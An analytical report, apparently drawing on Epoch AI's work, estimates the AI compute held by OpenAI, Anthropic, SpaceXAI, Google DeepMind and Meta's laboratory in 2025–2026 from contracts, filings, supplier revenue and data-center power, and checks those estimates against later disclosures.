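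The case for counting the chips that cloud companies use to run a developer's models for paying customers is that they do the same job as the developer's own inference chips, and the developer has usually received some of the revenue. The case against is that the cloud company controls them. OpenAI can't move Microsoft's chips from serving customers to training a new model, as it can with its own. It also earned less from Microsoft's sales than from its own, and has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from those sales since renegotiating the contract in April 2026.

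Epoch AI excludes these chips for OpenAI and includes them for Anthropic, following each company's accounting. Including them might raise the OpenAI estimate by as much as 25%, or about 435,000 H100e. In May, Epoch AI had given 50% as the upper bound.

For Anthropic, the estimate starts from the $360 million that it reportedly paid its cloud partners in 2025 as their share of sales. The partners received about half of the gross margin. If that margin was between 40% and 80% of revenue, they received between 20% and 40% of sales, and total sales through them were between $0.9 and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion, near the low end. It concludes that serving models through these partners used only about 10% of Anthropic's compute, because most of the compute went to research and training. If sales were $1.8 billion, the figure would be closer to 20%.

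The treatment of these chips changes the comparison between the two developers:

| Chips counted on partners' platforms | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's only (Epoch AI's choice) | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Both developers' | 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 55% |
| Neither developer's | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 61% |

Epoch AI's choice makes Anthropic look closest to OpenAI. It makes more sense to leave these chips out for both developers when judging how much compute each could put into research, and to count them for both when measuring how much of the world's compute runs each developer's models.

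The question matters more as sales through cloud partners grow. In early 2026, OpenAI claimed that Anthropic's annualized revenue would have been $22 billion, not $30 billion, under OpenAI's accounting methods. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI thought somewhat more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue was coming through cloud partners by then.

### SpaceXAI's chips

The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval of the three, because SpaceX has disclosed the number of chips at its main sites. Epoch AI adds up three components for the end of 2025:

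- Colossus 1, with 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells: 276,000 H100e
- The first cluster at Colossus 2, with 110,000 GB200s: 278,000 H100e
- Smaller sites and rented chips: about 61,000 H100e

These add up to 615,000, the median that Epoch AI gave when it launched the dataset. Its methodology page gives 635,000, an estimate that includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second cluster was already running, which can only raise the total.

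The date matters more here than the number of chips. SpaceX's prospectus gives the two sites' combined capacity as about 1 gigawatt at the end of March 2026, around the time the second cluster of 110,000 chips started. With that cluster, the sites had about 832,000 H100e, about 50% more than they probably had in December. Epoch AI judged from satellite images that Colossus 2 still had only its first cluster in January.

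The rented chips are the least certain part of the estimate. The company trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle in 2024 and may have kept renting them. According to the prospectus, its costs for "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, but much of that was probably depreciation on networks and buildings. Epoch AI considers cloud spending of $1 to $2 billion plausible, enough to rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100e at $2 an hour each. Even the upper figure would be less than a fifth of SpaceXAI's total.

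### What $15 billion a year buys at Colossus

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would pay for about 860,000 H100e. Colossus 1 has only about 280,000, so either Anthropic was getting another 580,000 at Colossus 2, more than half of that site's estimated total, or it was paying well over $2 an hour for each H100e.

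A similar contract suggests that the price is high. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, Google pays about $4.53 per H100e-hour. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, describes Anthropic's original payment as covering Colossus 1 alone, which would put Anthropic's price at $6.12 per H100e-hour.

Anthropic has since expanded the deal. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The table shows how many H100e each amount would rent.

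| Price per H100e-hour | $1.25 billion a month | $3.1 billion a month |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 860,000 | 2.1 million |
| $4.53 (Google's price) | 380,000 | 940,000 |
| $6.12 (the original deal, if it covered only Colossus 1) | 280,000 | 690,000 |

The estimate of 2.1 million H100e can't be right. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring the two sites' total to just under 2.1 million, and SpaceX also has to supply Google and its own laboratory. Anthropic must therefore be paying well over $2.

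Anthropic has a reason to accept such prices. It says customers want more compute than it has, and while it usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, Colossus was available immediately. The hourly price of GPUs also rose by about 30% that year. Either party can end the agreements on short notice from early 2027, and flexible contracts generally cost more than long ones.

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes how these prices affected Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic's compute expense rose 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $9.86 billion. About $5.0 billion of that was for short-term compute, which Anthropic says costs "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. SpaceX reported revenue of $5.03 billion in the third quarter from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Neither company has said that the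 two amounts are for the same chips.

An analyst who divided the whole $9.86 billion by a long-term price of $1.50 would estimate 3.0 million H100e. Applying Google's price to the short-term part gives a very different result:

- $4.86 billion on multi-year contracts at $1.50 an hour: 1.5 million H100e
- $5.0 billion on short-term contracts at $4.53 an hour: 0.5 million H100e

The total of about 2.0 million H100e depends on both assumed prices, but data center evidence makes it plausible. The Indiana campus grew by about 350,000 H100e between the end of 2025 and October 2026. Adding that growth and Colossus 1 to Anthropic's 1.19 million gives 1.8 million, not counting any chips at Colossus 2 or new TPUs.

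Estimating Anthropic's computing power from its bills at $2 an hour would give too low a figure for 2025, when it used cheap chips on long contracts, and too high a figure for the third quarter of 2026, when half the money went to expensive short-term rentals.

### The picture in December 2026

Epoch AI has not published a formal estimate for the end of 2026, and the new evidence is uneven. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26 and amended it twice in the next two weeks. OpenAI filed only confidentially, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, so outsiders can't read its accounts. It then postponed its listing, and in November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

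The best evidence for OpenAI is Brockman's testimony that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If spending rose smoothly again, it would reach an annual rate of about $83 billion by the end of December. That would be enough to rent 4.7 million H100e at $2 an hour each, or 6.3 million at $1.50.

Some outside forecasts from the spring put OpenAI at 5 to 6 gigawatts by then, according to Epoch AI. If all the added capacity held GB200s, OpenAI would have 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. The two methods give overlapping estimates, but both depend on plans made early in the year. OpenAI has not published the total power it has running.

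The same forecasts put Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts, which now looks too high. In early 2026 it was spending at most about $10 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, its multi-year contracts in the third quarter would have paid for about 2 gigawatts. Even if it had also used every chip at both Colossus sites, which have about 1.2 gigawatts of IT power, it would have had only a little over 3 gigawatts. To reach 5 by December, it would have had to grow by more than half in a single quarter.

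Anthropic's contracts point to fast growth after that. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs between 2027 and 2031. The amended prospectus of November 10 shows $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is 79% more than Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. Very little of it can still be canceled or depends on suppliers first obtaining financing, buildings or permits. Cape Fear Advisors note that such arrangements made up $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due over the same period in the previous version of the prospectus.

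Anthropic's compute could grow faster than its spending, because it plans to replace short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available. If it moved $5 billion of quarterly spending from chips that rent for $4.53 an hour per H100e to chips that rent for $1.50, it would get about three times as many H100e.

SpaceXAI's computing power is the hardest to estimate because its parent, SpaceX, now rents out so many of its chips. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI estimated that about 1.1 million of these were available to SpaceXAI, but it subtracted only Colossus 1. Google will rent about 280,000 more from October, and the AI company Reflection rents a smaller amount. If Anthropic pays the same price as Google, its full $3.1 billion a month would cover about 940,000. SpaceXAI would then have little more than 100,000 H100e left at the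 two sites, far less than a year earlier, unless SpaceX has already installed many of the chips it plans to add by early 2027.

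## Compute used by Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get most of their chips from their parent companies, Alphabet and Meta. Both parents report their capital spending every quarter, and analysts can estimate their chip purchases from suppliers' revenue. But neither parent publishes how many of its chips its laboratory gets, which makes the laboratories' compute harder to estimate than Anthropic's.

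Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes three main uses for a hyperscaler's AI chips: renting them to customers, supplying the company's own AI lab, and running AI in its products. Epoch AI can't tell which use is largest. Meta's recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, are large models that need many GPUs of their own.

The definition of a laboratory's compute is also unclear. Epoch AI includes the chips that run a laboratory's models for users as well as those used for research. The AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results belong to Search, but they use DeepMind's Gemini models, so Epoch AI counts the chips that run them as DeepMind's. Epoch AI tries to leave out advertising systems, although some of DeepMind's research may support them. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told a conference that Gemini and other frontier models were "supporting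 the entire company" (Alphabet, 2026), so Alphabet itself might struggle to separate DeepMind's compute from the rest of its own.

### From Google's chips to DeepMind's

Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025, estimates how many were running, and then estimates DeepMind's share. The table shows the inputs.

| Input | Middle value | 90% interval | Basis |
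|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned | 1.23 million H100e | 0.95–1.58 million | Estimate from Nvidia's revenue |
| TPUs owned | 3.73 million H100e | 3.07–4.55 million | Estimate from Broadcom's revenue |
| Share of chips running | 69% | 55–88% | Assumed deployment lag |
| Google Cloud's share of compute | 50% | 45–55% | Company statement |
| DeepMind's share of the Cloud half | 35% | 20–61% | Judgment |
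| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40–81% | Judgment |

At the middle values, the calculation is:

- 4.98 million H100e × 69% = about 3.4 million running
- (50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46% for DeepMind
- 3.42 million × 46% = about 1.58 million H100e

The 90% interval for the result is 1.01 to 2.55 million.

Only Google Cloud's share comes from a company statement, and the evidence for 2025 is secondhand. According to a press report that Epoch AI relies on, Ashkenazi told a Morgan Stanley conference that Google expected to give Cloud about half of its computing capacity that year. The statements in Alphabet's own transcripts are about 2026. In February, she expected "just over half" of the company's machine learning compute to go to Cloud that year, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript* (2026). In March, she said "approximately half or just over half". She did not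 specify whether she was measuring power, money or computing speed.

Raising Cloud's share from 45% to 55% lowers the estimate for DeepMind only from 1.61 to 1.54 million H100e, so most of the uncertainty comes from other inputs, especially the two shares that Epoch AI had to set by its own judgment.

Part of the Cloud half is counted as DeepMind's because Google Cloud sells Gemini to businesses as well as renting out chips. Epoch AI doubts that serving Gemini to businesses used more than 1 million H100e. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Google third in sales of AI to businesses, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e for all its inference.

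Another of Ashkenazi's remarks supports putting DeepMind's share of the Cloud half below 50%. She said in March that Google mostly uses TPUs internally. If its Nvidia chips therefore mainly serve Cloud customers, they account for about 850,000 of the 1.71 million H100e in the Cloud half. The other 860,000 or so are TPUs, which had to run Gemini for businesses and also supply customers who rent TPUs, such as Anthropic. Unless Google ran much of Gemini on Nvidia chips, DeepMind's share could not have been much above 50%.

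There is less evidence about the other half. Alphabet's shared research expenses suggest that DeepMind's research budget was close to OpenAI's. Google also had strong reasons to give DeepMind plenty of chips, since in 2023 its leaders saw ChatGPT and similar products as a threat to the survival of its search business. But Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's and probably needs a lot of compute too, as do services such as translation, maps and self-driving cars. Epoch AI's 57% is a guess based on both DeepMind's importance to Google and these other needs.

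### SemiAnalysis's higher figure

SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of Google's compute went to DeepMind training, which presumably includes research. This is hard to reconcile with Google Cloud having half of the compute, because DeepMind's training isn't part of Cloud and would have taken 80% of the other half. That would have left only 10%, or about 340,000 H100e, for the Gemini app, AI Overviews, advertising, YouTube and everything else. By comparison, Epoch AI's estimates imply that Meta used more than 800,000 H100e outside Meta Superintelligence Labs, mostly for recommendations.

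Epoch AI treats the 40% as evidence that DeepMind's share is large, but does not adopt the figure. At Epoch AI's middle values, DeepMind had about 975,000 H100e outside Google Cloud for training, research and consumer products combined. SemiAnalysis's percentage would give DeepMind 1.37 million for training and research alone. Adding Epoch AI's figure for Gemini on Google Cloud would bring the total to almost 2 million, before counting consumer products. That is about a quarter above Epoch AI's median but well within its interval.

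The two figures may not measure the same thing. Nvidia's chips cost Google much more per H100e than TPUs do. If Ashkenazi meant half the money, and Cloud had most of the Nvidia chips, Cloud would have had less than half the compute. That would leave more compute for DeepMind's training and Google's other products. SemiAnalysis may also have counted a different set of chips.

### Meta's laboratory and its recommendation systems

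Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, made up of 1.84 million from Nvidia and about 460,000 from AMD. The rest of the calculation is:

- 2.31 million H100e × 74% = about 1.72 million running
- 1.72 million × 52% = about 892,000 for Meta Superintelligence Labs
- 892,000 + 91,000 rented = 983,000 H100e

Epoch AI's published estimate is 996,000, with a 90% interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million. This is slightly higher than the sum above because Epoch AI takes the median of its random draws, which need not equal the result of combining the median inputs.

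Meta Superintelligence Labs' share of Meta's compute is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI uses a range of 33% to 80%, which it calls "vibe-sy". Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that recommendation systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the lab.

Meta's own statements are of limited use for estimating how much of its AI spending went to generative AI. In early 2025 it said that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, which includes recommendations, and not to generative AI. But some of the core business's capex had nothing to do with AI. Generative AI could have received up to about 49% of all capex without contradicting Meta's statement. That would be 70% of the AI spending if 70% of capex was for AI of any kind, or 82% if only 60% was. The statement also sets no minimum for generative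 AI, and Meta made it before it began hiring heavily for the new laboratory that summer.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later promised Meta Superintelligence Labs "by far the greatest compute per researcher". To estimate the lab's total compute from that promise, an analyst would need to know how many people Meta counts as researchers and whether the promise covers large training runs and inference.

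Late in 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it said would train frontier models, which gives a better minimum for that year. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 562,000 H100e running at the time, so the cluster was 18% of the total. Epoch AI assumes a share of 25% to 80% for that year, which gives an estimate of 248,000 H100e, compared with 420,000 for DeepMind at the same date.

By these estimates, both laboratories' compute grew about fourfold in 2025. The estimates are weak evidence of that growth, because Epoch AI had to guess each laboratory's share of its parent company's compute in both years. Most of the estimated growth comes from the parent companies' purchases, which raised the number of running H100e about 3.6-fold at Google and threefold at Meta.

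### A ceiling from CoreWeave's accounts

Meta also began signing large contracts to rent compute in the second half of 2025. The reported deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius, another neocloud, would together cost about $7 to $8 billion a year if the Oracle deal lasts six years. Epoch AI assumes a middle price of $1.34 per H100e-hour for Meta, at which $7.5 billion a year would rent about 640,000 H100e. Including all of this in the end-of-2025 estimate for Meta's laboratory would raise it by more than half.

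CoreWeave's accounts show that Meta was using much less of its contract than that. CoreWeave discloses the share of its revenue that comes from each customer above 10%, without naming them. In the first quarter of 2026, it had about $2 billion of revenue. One customer accounted for 45% of this and another for 20%, and no other customer exceeded 10%. Epoch AI is almost certain that the two were Microsoft and OpenAI. The ceiling for Meta is therefore:

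- $2 billion × 10% = $200 million a quarter, or $800 million a year
- $800 million ÷ ($1.34 × 8,760 hours) = 68,000 H100e

Meta's contract with CoreWeave is worth about $2.3 billion a year, so no more than about a third of the contracted capacity could have been active on average that quarter. CoreWeave's chief executive had said the capacity would come online in 2026, so Meta was probably using even less of it in December 2025.

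This method works for any supplier that reports its large customers. It gives an estimate for a customer above the reporting threshold and a ceiling for one below it. If OpenAI was the 20% customer, it was spending about $1.6 billion a year with CoreWeave, enough to rent 114,000 to 140,000 H100e at $1.30 to $1.60 an hour.

The method depends on identifying the customers correctly. If Meta had been the 20% customer, it would have been spending twice the supposed ceiling. The ceiling is also an average for the quarter, so Meta could have been spending at a higher rate by the end of March. The ceiling rises with the supplier's revenue, so a customer could spend almost $8 billion a year at a supplier ten times CoreWeave's size without reaching 10%.

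CoreWeave's accounts can't be used to bound how much Meta rented from Google, Oracle or Nebius. Epoch AI assumes a 25% chance that Meta was renting nothing under any of these contracts at the end of 2025. If Meta was renting, Epoch AI expects it was spending $0.5 to $3.5 billion a year. Including the chance of no rental, the median is about $1.06 billion a year, which gives the 91,000 H100e in the estimate. For simplicity, Epoch AI assigns all of this computing power to Meta Superintelligence Labs.

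### Comparison with OpenAI

At the end of 2025, Google owned almost three times as much compute as OpenAI rented, but DeepMind did not necessarily have more than OpenAI. DeepMind would have needed 51% of Google's running chips to match OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate of DeepMind's share is 46%, with an interval of 32% to 67%. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is roughly a 40% chance that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI.

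The comparison also depends on what counts as each developer's compute. DeepMind's total includes about 600,000 H100e that run Gemini for Google Cloud's business customers, while OpenAI's total excludes the equivalent chips at Microsoft. Including them could raise OpenAI's total to as much as 2.18 million H100e, and DeepMind would then need 64% of Google's running chips to match it.

Epoch AI also used its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic to judge DeepMind's shares of Google's compute. Its estimates for DeepMind and OpenAI are therefore similar partly because of this method, and their similarity is only weak evidence that either is accurate.

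Meta's laboratory is much less likely than DeepMind to have had as much compute as OpenAI. To match OpenAI, it would have needed about 96% of Meta's running chips, even with all the compute Epoch AI thinks it rented. That would have left almost none for the recommendation systems behind Meta's advertising business of more than $200 billion a year. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that Meta's laboratory probably had less compute than OpenAI, but that it was unclear whether DeepMind did.

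### Google's allocation in 2026

Alphabet has since described its priorities but given no new percentages. On its July 2026 results call, an analyst asked how it divided compute between its own needs and Cloud customers. Futurum's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* (2026) reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai put frontier model development first, then products such as Search and YouTube, then serving Gemini to Cloud customers. Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers* also reports that Google's own models come first when it allocates TPUs.

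Pichai's order of priorities doesn't show whether DeepMind's total share of compute rose. Epoch AI counts both frontier model development, which he put first, and Gemini for Cloud customers, which he put last, as DeepMind's compute. A low-priority use can also get a large share, since Ashkenazi had said that Cloud would receive just over half of the compute in 2026.

Demand grew in both halves of the business. By October, according to IBTimes UK, the Gemini app had a billion users and Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Google Cloud's revenue had roughly doubled. But these figures are poor measures of the chips each half used, because the computing used per token or dollar can change quickly.

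Google's compute is also becoming harder to estimate from its chip purchases because, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July, the company is renting more capacity from other companies. According to La Gazette France's *La publicité ralentit chez Google*, Google rents this capacity to serve Cloud customers, which could leave more of Google's own chips for DeepMind.

TPU sales lower the estimate. Google Cloud first recorded revenue from selling TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026, and most of the revenue from the deals it had signed will come in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows* (2026). Anyone repeating Epoch AI's calculation for the end of 2026 will have to subtract the TPUs Google sold and add the capacity it rented before estimating DeepMind's share. Ashkenazi's "just over half" may also need adjusting, because she did not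 say whether it included chips Google rents from others.

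## How the estimates compare with figures disclosed later

Neither Alphabet nor Meta has published what share of its chips goes to its AI laboratory, so outsiders can't check the estimates for those laboratories directly. They can check some of the steps behind the estimates against chip counts and power figures that suppliers and data center owners have since disclosed. A disclosure is a fair test only if the estimator hadn't already used it.

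### Chip counts

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwells through October, not counting China. Epoch AI compared these figures with its revenue-based model. The last row of the table gives both in H100e, counting each Blackwell as the usual 2.53.

| | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
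| Hopper GPUs | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| All GPUs | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Total H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The estimated total number of chips is almost right because the overcount of Hoppers largely cancels the undercount of Blackwells. The errors cancel less in computing power, because each Blackwell provides two and a half times as much as a Hopper.

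Huang's figures were probably rounded, and 4.3 million Hoppers would round to 4 million. Rounding doesn't explain the Blackwell gap as easily. Huang's Blackwell figure was 6 million, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately, so it corresponds to 3 million GPUs. If he rounded to the nearest million, Nvidia had shipped at least 2.75 million Blackwell GPUs, and the model's estimate was still about 8% too low.

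Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hoppers. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers were worth about $7.7 billion at the model's middle price for 2025, enough to buy about 195,000 of the 460,000 missing Blackwells. To account for the rest, the average Blackwell price would have to be about $36,000, 9% less than the model's middle prices imply. This is possible because Epoch AI priced every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, but Nvidia also sells cheaper versions.

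The Hopper comparison is the weaker test, because Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices partly to fit Huang's statement. It describes no such adjustment for Blackwells, so the 15% error is the better guide to how the model performs on a new chip.

Estimates of Amazon's chips were less accurate. Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, 79% more than the 1.4 million Amazon later disclosed. Even the wide interval from a later version of the method only just includes Amazon's figure. Nvidia reports its chip revenue and Amazon doesn't, which probably explains most of the difference in accuracy.

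Press reports of spending, another common input, were close to the disclosed figure in the one case where a company later published accounts. The reported $6.8 billion for Anthropic's cloud compute in 2025 was 7% below the $7.3 billion in its prospectus, a figure that also included other infrastructure.

### Power

Data center owners seldom publish how much power a site can use, so Epoch AI has tested its cooling model mostly against other estimates. In the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity, one of them from the permit for Google's site in Omaha, the model was almost exactly right. In the other cases, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as the power needed by a known number of chips.

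These results overstate how accurate the model would be at a new site, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data. Its largest error was bigger before the tuning. On a page about construction speeds, Epoch AI describes the errors as a factor of 1.5 or less, a figure that may come from an earlier version of the model.

Epoch AI's rule is that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The rule sets no limit on how far off the other 20% can be. For example, the original estimate for Microsoft's site in Wisconsin was about four times too high.

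Colossus 2 was a better test because Epoch AI published its estimate before the company gave details. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that the site had reached 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI responded with a satellite image and an estimate of only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (Tom's Hardware).

Four months later, SpaceX's prospectus supported Epoch AI's January estimate of 350 MW for Colossus 2. It gave Colossus 1 and 2 a combined capacity of about 1 gigawatt, and Epoch AI notes that SpaceX elsewhere gave the same figure for the end of March. Colossus 2 alone could hardly have had that much in January. SpaceX listed 210 MW for the site's first cluster and 220 MW for its second, which Epoch AI believes was running by April. The 350 MW estimate is plausible because cooling for the second cluster was still being installed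 in January.

SpaceX's figures also provide a check on how much power each chip needs:

- First cluster: 210 MW ÷ 110,000 GB200s = 1,909 W per chip
- Second cluster: 220 MW ÷ 110,000 GB300s = 2,000 W per chip

Epoch AI uses 1,833 and 1,944 watts of server power per chip, 3 to 4% less than SpaceX's figures. This comparison relies on Epoch AI's assumption that SpaceX's "compute power" means the servers alone. If SpaceX included the equipment around them, Epoch AI's figures for IT power per chip would be about 10% too high. Either error is small compared with the uncertainty in the cooling model.

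### The first counts

Voronoi lists Epoch AI's October 2024 estimates of computing power owned in mid-2024, including 1.24 million H100e for Google and 400,000 for Meta. Epoch AI now estimates that Google owned 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 and Meta 829,000. Its model implies that Google owned about 51% of its year-end total in mid-2024, or roughly 690,000 H100e, and Meta about 47%, or roughly 390,000.

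| Company | Estimate made in October 2024 | Later estimate for the same date |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.24 million H100e | About 690,000 H100e |
| Meta | 400,000 H100e | About 390,000 H100e |

Some of Google's 44% drop occurs because Epoch AI now uses chips' 8-bit ratings, whereas You and Owen used 16-bit ratings. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so a chip that is no faster in 8-bit now counts for half as much relative to an H100.

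The 2024 estimate included at least 600,000 H100e of Google TPUs, according to The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power*. If those TPUs counted for half as much in the new unit, Google's total would fall to 940,000, still about a third above the later estimate. To explain the whole drop this way, TPUs would have to make up 1.1 million of the original 1.24 million, leaving only about 140,000 H100e of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimated that Google had 433,000 at the end of the year. The 2024 estimate was therefore probably too high for Google even in the unit it used.

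The 2024 estimate for Meta is close to the later one partly by coincidence. It did not include AMD chips, which made up about a quarter of Meta's compute in the later estimate. If AMD's share was the same in mid-2024, Meta had about 285,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, and the 2024 estimate of 400,000 was 40% too high.

Meta's forecast is a slightly better check. Meta expected to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of 603,000 from Nvidia chips alone. But Meta published its forecast long before Epoch AI made this estimate, and the number of chips it received may have differed from the forecast.

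*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated how much compute individual developers had at the end of 2024. It was background for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The table compares its estimates with the figures Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Developer | Dean | Epoch AI | Epoch AI's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 460,000 H100e | 384,000 H100e | 276,000–485,000 |
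| Anthropic | 360,000 H100e | 209,000 H100e | 145,000–298,000 |
| xAI | 200,000 H100e | 203,000 H100e | 171,000–237,000 |

Dean based his OpenAI figure on reports of the company's costs. His figure falls between the results of Epoch AI's power model and its spending model, which gives 506,000.

Dean's figure for Anthropic included much of a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips that he thought Amazon had recently added. Those chips would be equivalent to 264,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of Anthropic. If Dean meant the Indiana campus, he counted it about six months early, since Epoch AI dates the first working buildings there to June 2025.

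### Projected and actual opening dates

When Epoch AI opened its data center database in November 2025, it projected that five American sites would reach 1 gigawatt of total facility power in 2026. The table compares those projections with its estimates from late November 2026. IT power is converted to total power by multiplying it by Epoch AI's default peak PUE, which is 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for the others.

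| Site | Projected month for 1 GW of total power | IT power, November 2026 | Total power, November 2026 | When it passed 1 GW of total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.24 GW | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.74 GW | June 2026 |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville, Georgia | March 2026 | 636 MW | 0.76 GW | Not yet |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.81 GW | Not yet |
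| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene, Texas | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.15 GW | November 2026 |

All five sites missed the month in which they were projected to reach 1 gigawatt. Three reached it two to four months late, and the other two still had not reached it after a delay of at least six months. Those two would need a peak PUE of about 1.5 or 1.6 to have reached it already, which is implausible for Microsoft or Meta.

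The two kinds of power are easy to confuse, and Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* described Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt dates as dates for IT power. In IT power, only the Indiana campus and Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt by the end of November. The Indiana campus did so in October, so comparing that date with the January projection would give a delay of nine months instead of two.

Epoch AI's default assumption that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished may partly explain the delays. One group of buildings in Indiana took more than seven months. According to a data file Epoch AI published around mid-2026, it had expected the next two buildings there to open on June 21, 2026, but moved the date to October 19 after a June image showed unfinished generators and cooling equipment around them.

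Fayetteville may be both late and smaller than Epoch AI first thought. The mid-2026 file listed 740,000 H100e at the site from June, close to the 769,000 in November, so most of the computing equipment Epoch AI expected by then may have arrived on time. Epoch AI had said from the start that the site was a borderline case for 1 gigawatt. Prometheus looks more like an ordinary delay. The same file showed it passing 1 million H100e by October, but in November it was at 770,000.

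Epoch AI's automatic log has Abilene growing from 618 to 824 MW on November 1, but the mid-2026 file had already projected an increase for exactly that day, so the date probably comes from the projection rather than an observation. Oracle's September announcement that six buildings were complete is firmer evidence. Until October 28, Epoch AI still listed 421 MW at Abilene, which is about four buildings at the 103 MW each that Oracle reported. Epoch AI had the power per building almost exactly right but missed that two more buildings had opened.

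Epoch AI projected the size of Colossus 2 more accurately than the date. In November 2025 it expected the site to be the most powerful data center of 2026, with the equivalent of 1.4 million H100 chips. A year later it estimated 1.475 million, 5% more.

Company announcements can be much more misleading than these projections. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that the Indiana campus became "fully operational" in October 2025, although only seven of its 30 planned buildings were running. Epoch AI put those seven at 398 MW of IT power, or about 480 MW in total, compared with 2.2 GW planned for the full campus.

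### AI 2027's forecast of world compute

Dean also expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. He got this rate by multiplying a 1.35-fold annual improvement in chip efficiency by a 1.65-fold annual increase in chip production. He thought advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit production.

Compute grew faster than that in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The sales figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* imply growth of about 2.8-fold in 2025, if compute grew at the same rate in the first half of the year as in the second. Roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, so these rates imply a total of 6 to 7 million a year earlier.

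| Date | Dean's forecast | Based on Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6–7 million H100e |
| End of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million H100e |
| End of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 52 million H100e, if the total grows 2.6-fold in 2026, as it did in the year to mid-2026 |

Dean's figure of 18 million chips for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low, partly by luck, because he started from too high a total and then forecast too little growth. If he meant only chips already running, his figure was slightly too high. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running, assuming installation took one quarter.

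Dean's estimate of growth was too low partly because he underestimated packaging. TSMC's packaging capacity rose about 1.9-fold in 2025, close to the doubling he thought possible before he allowed for harder manufacturing. Combined with his figure for chip efficiency, that increase would have raised annual production about 2.5-fold, instead of the 2.2-fold he estimated.

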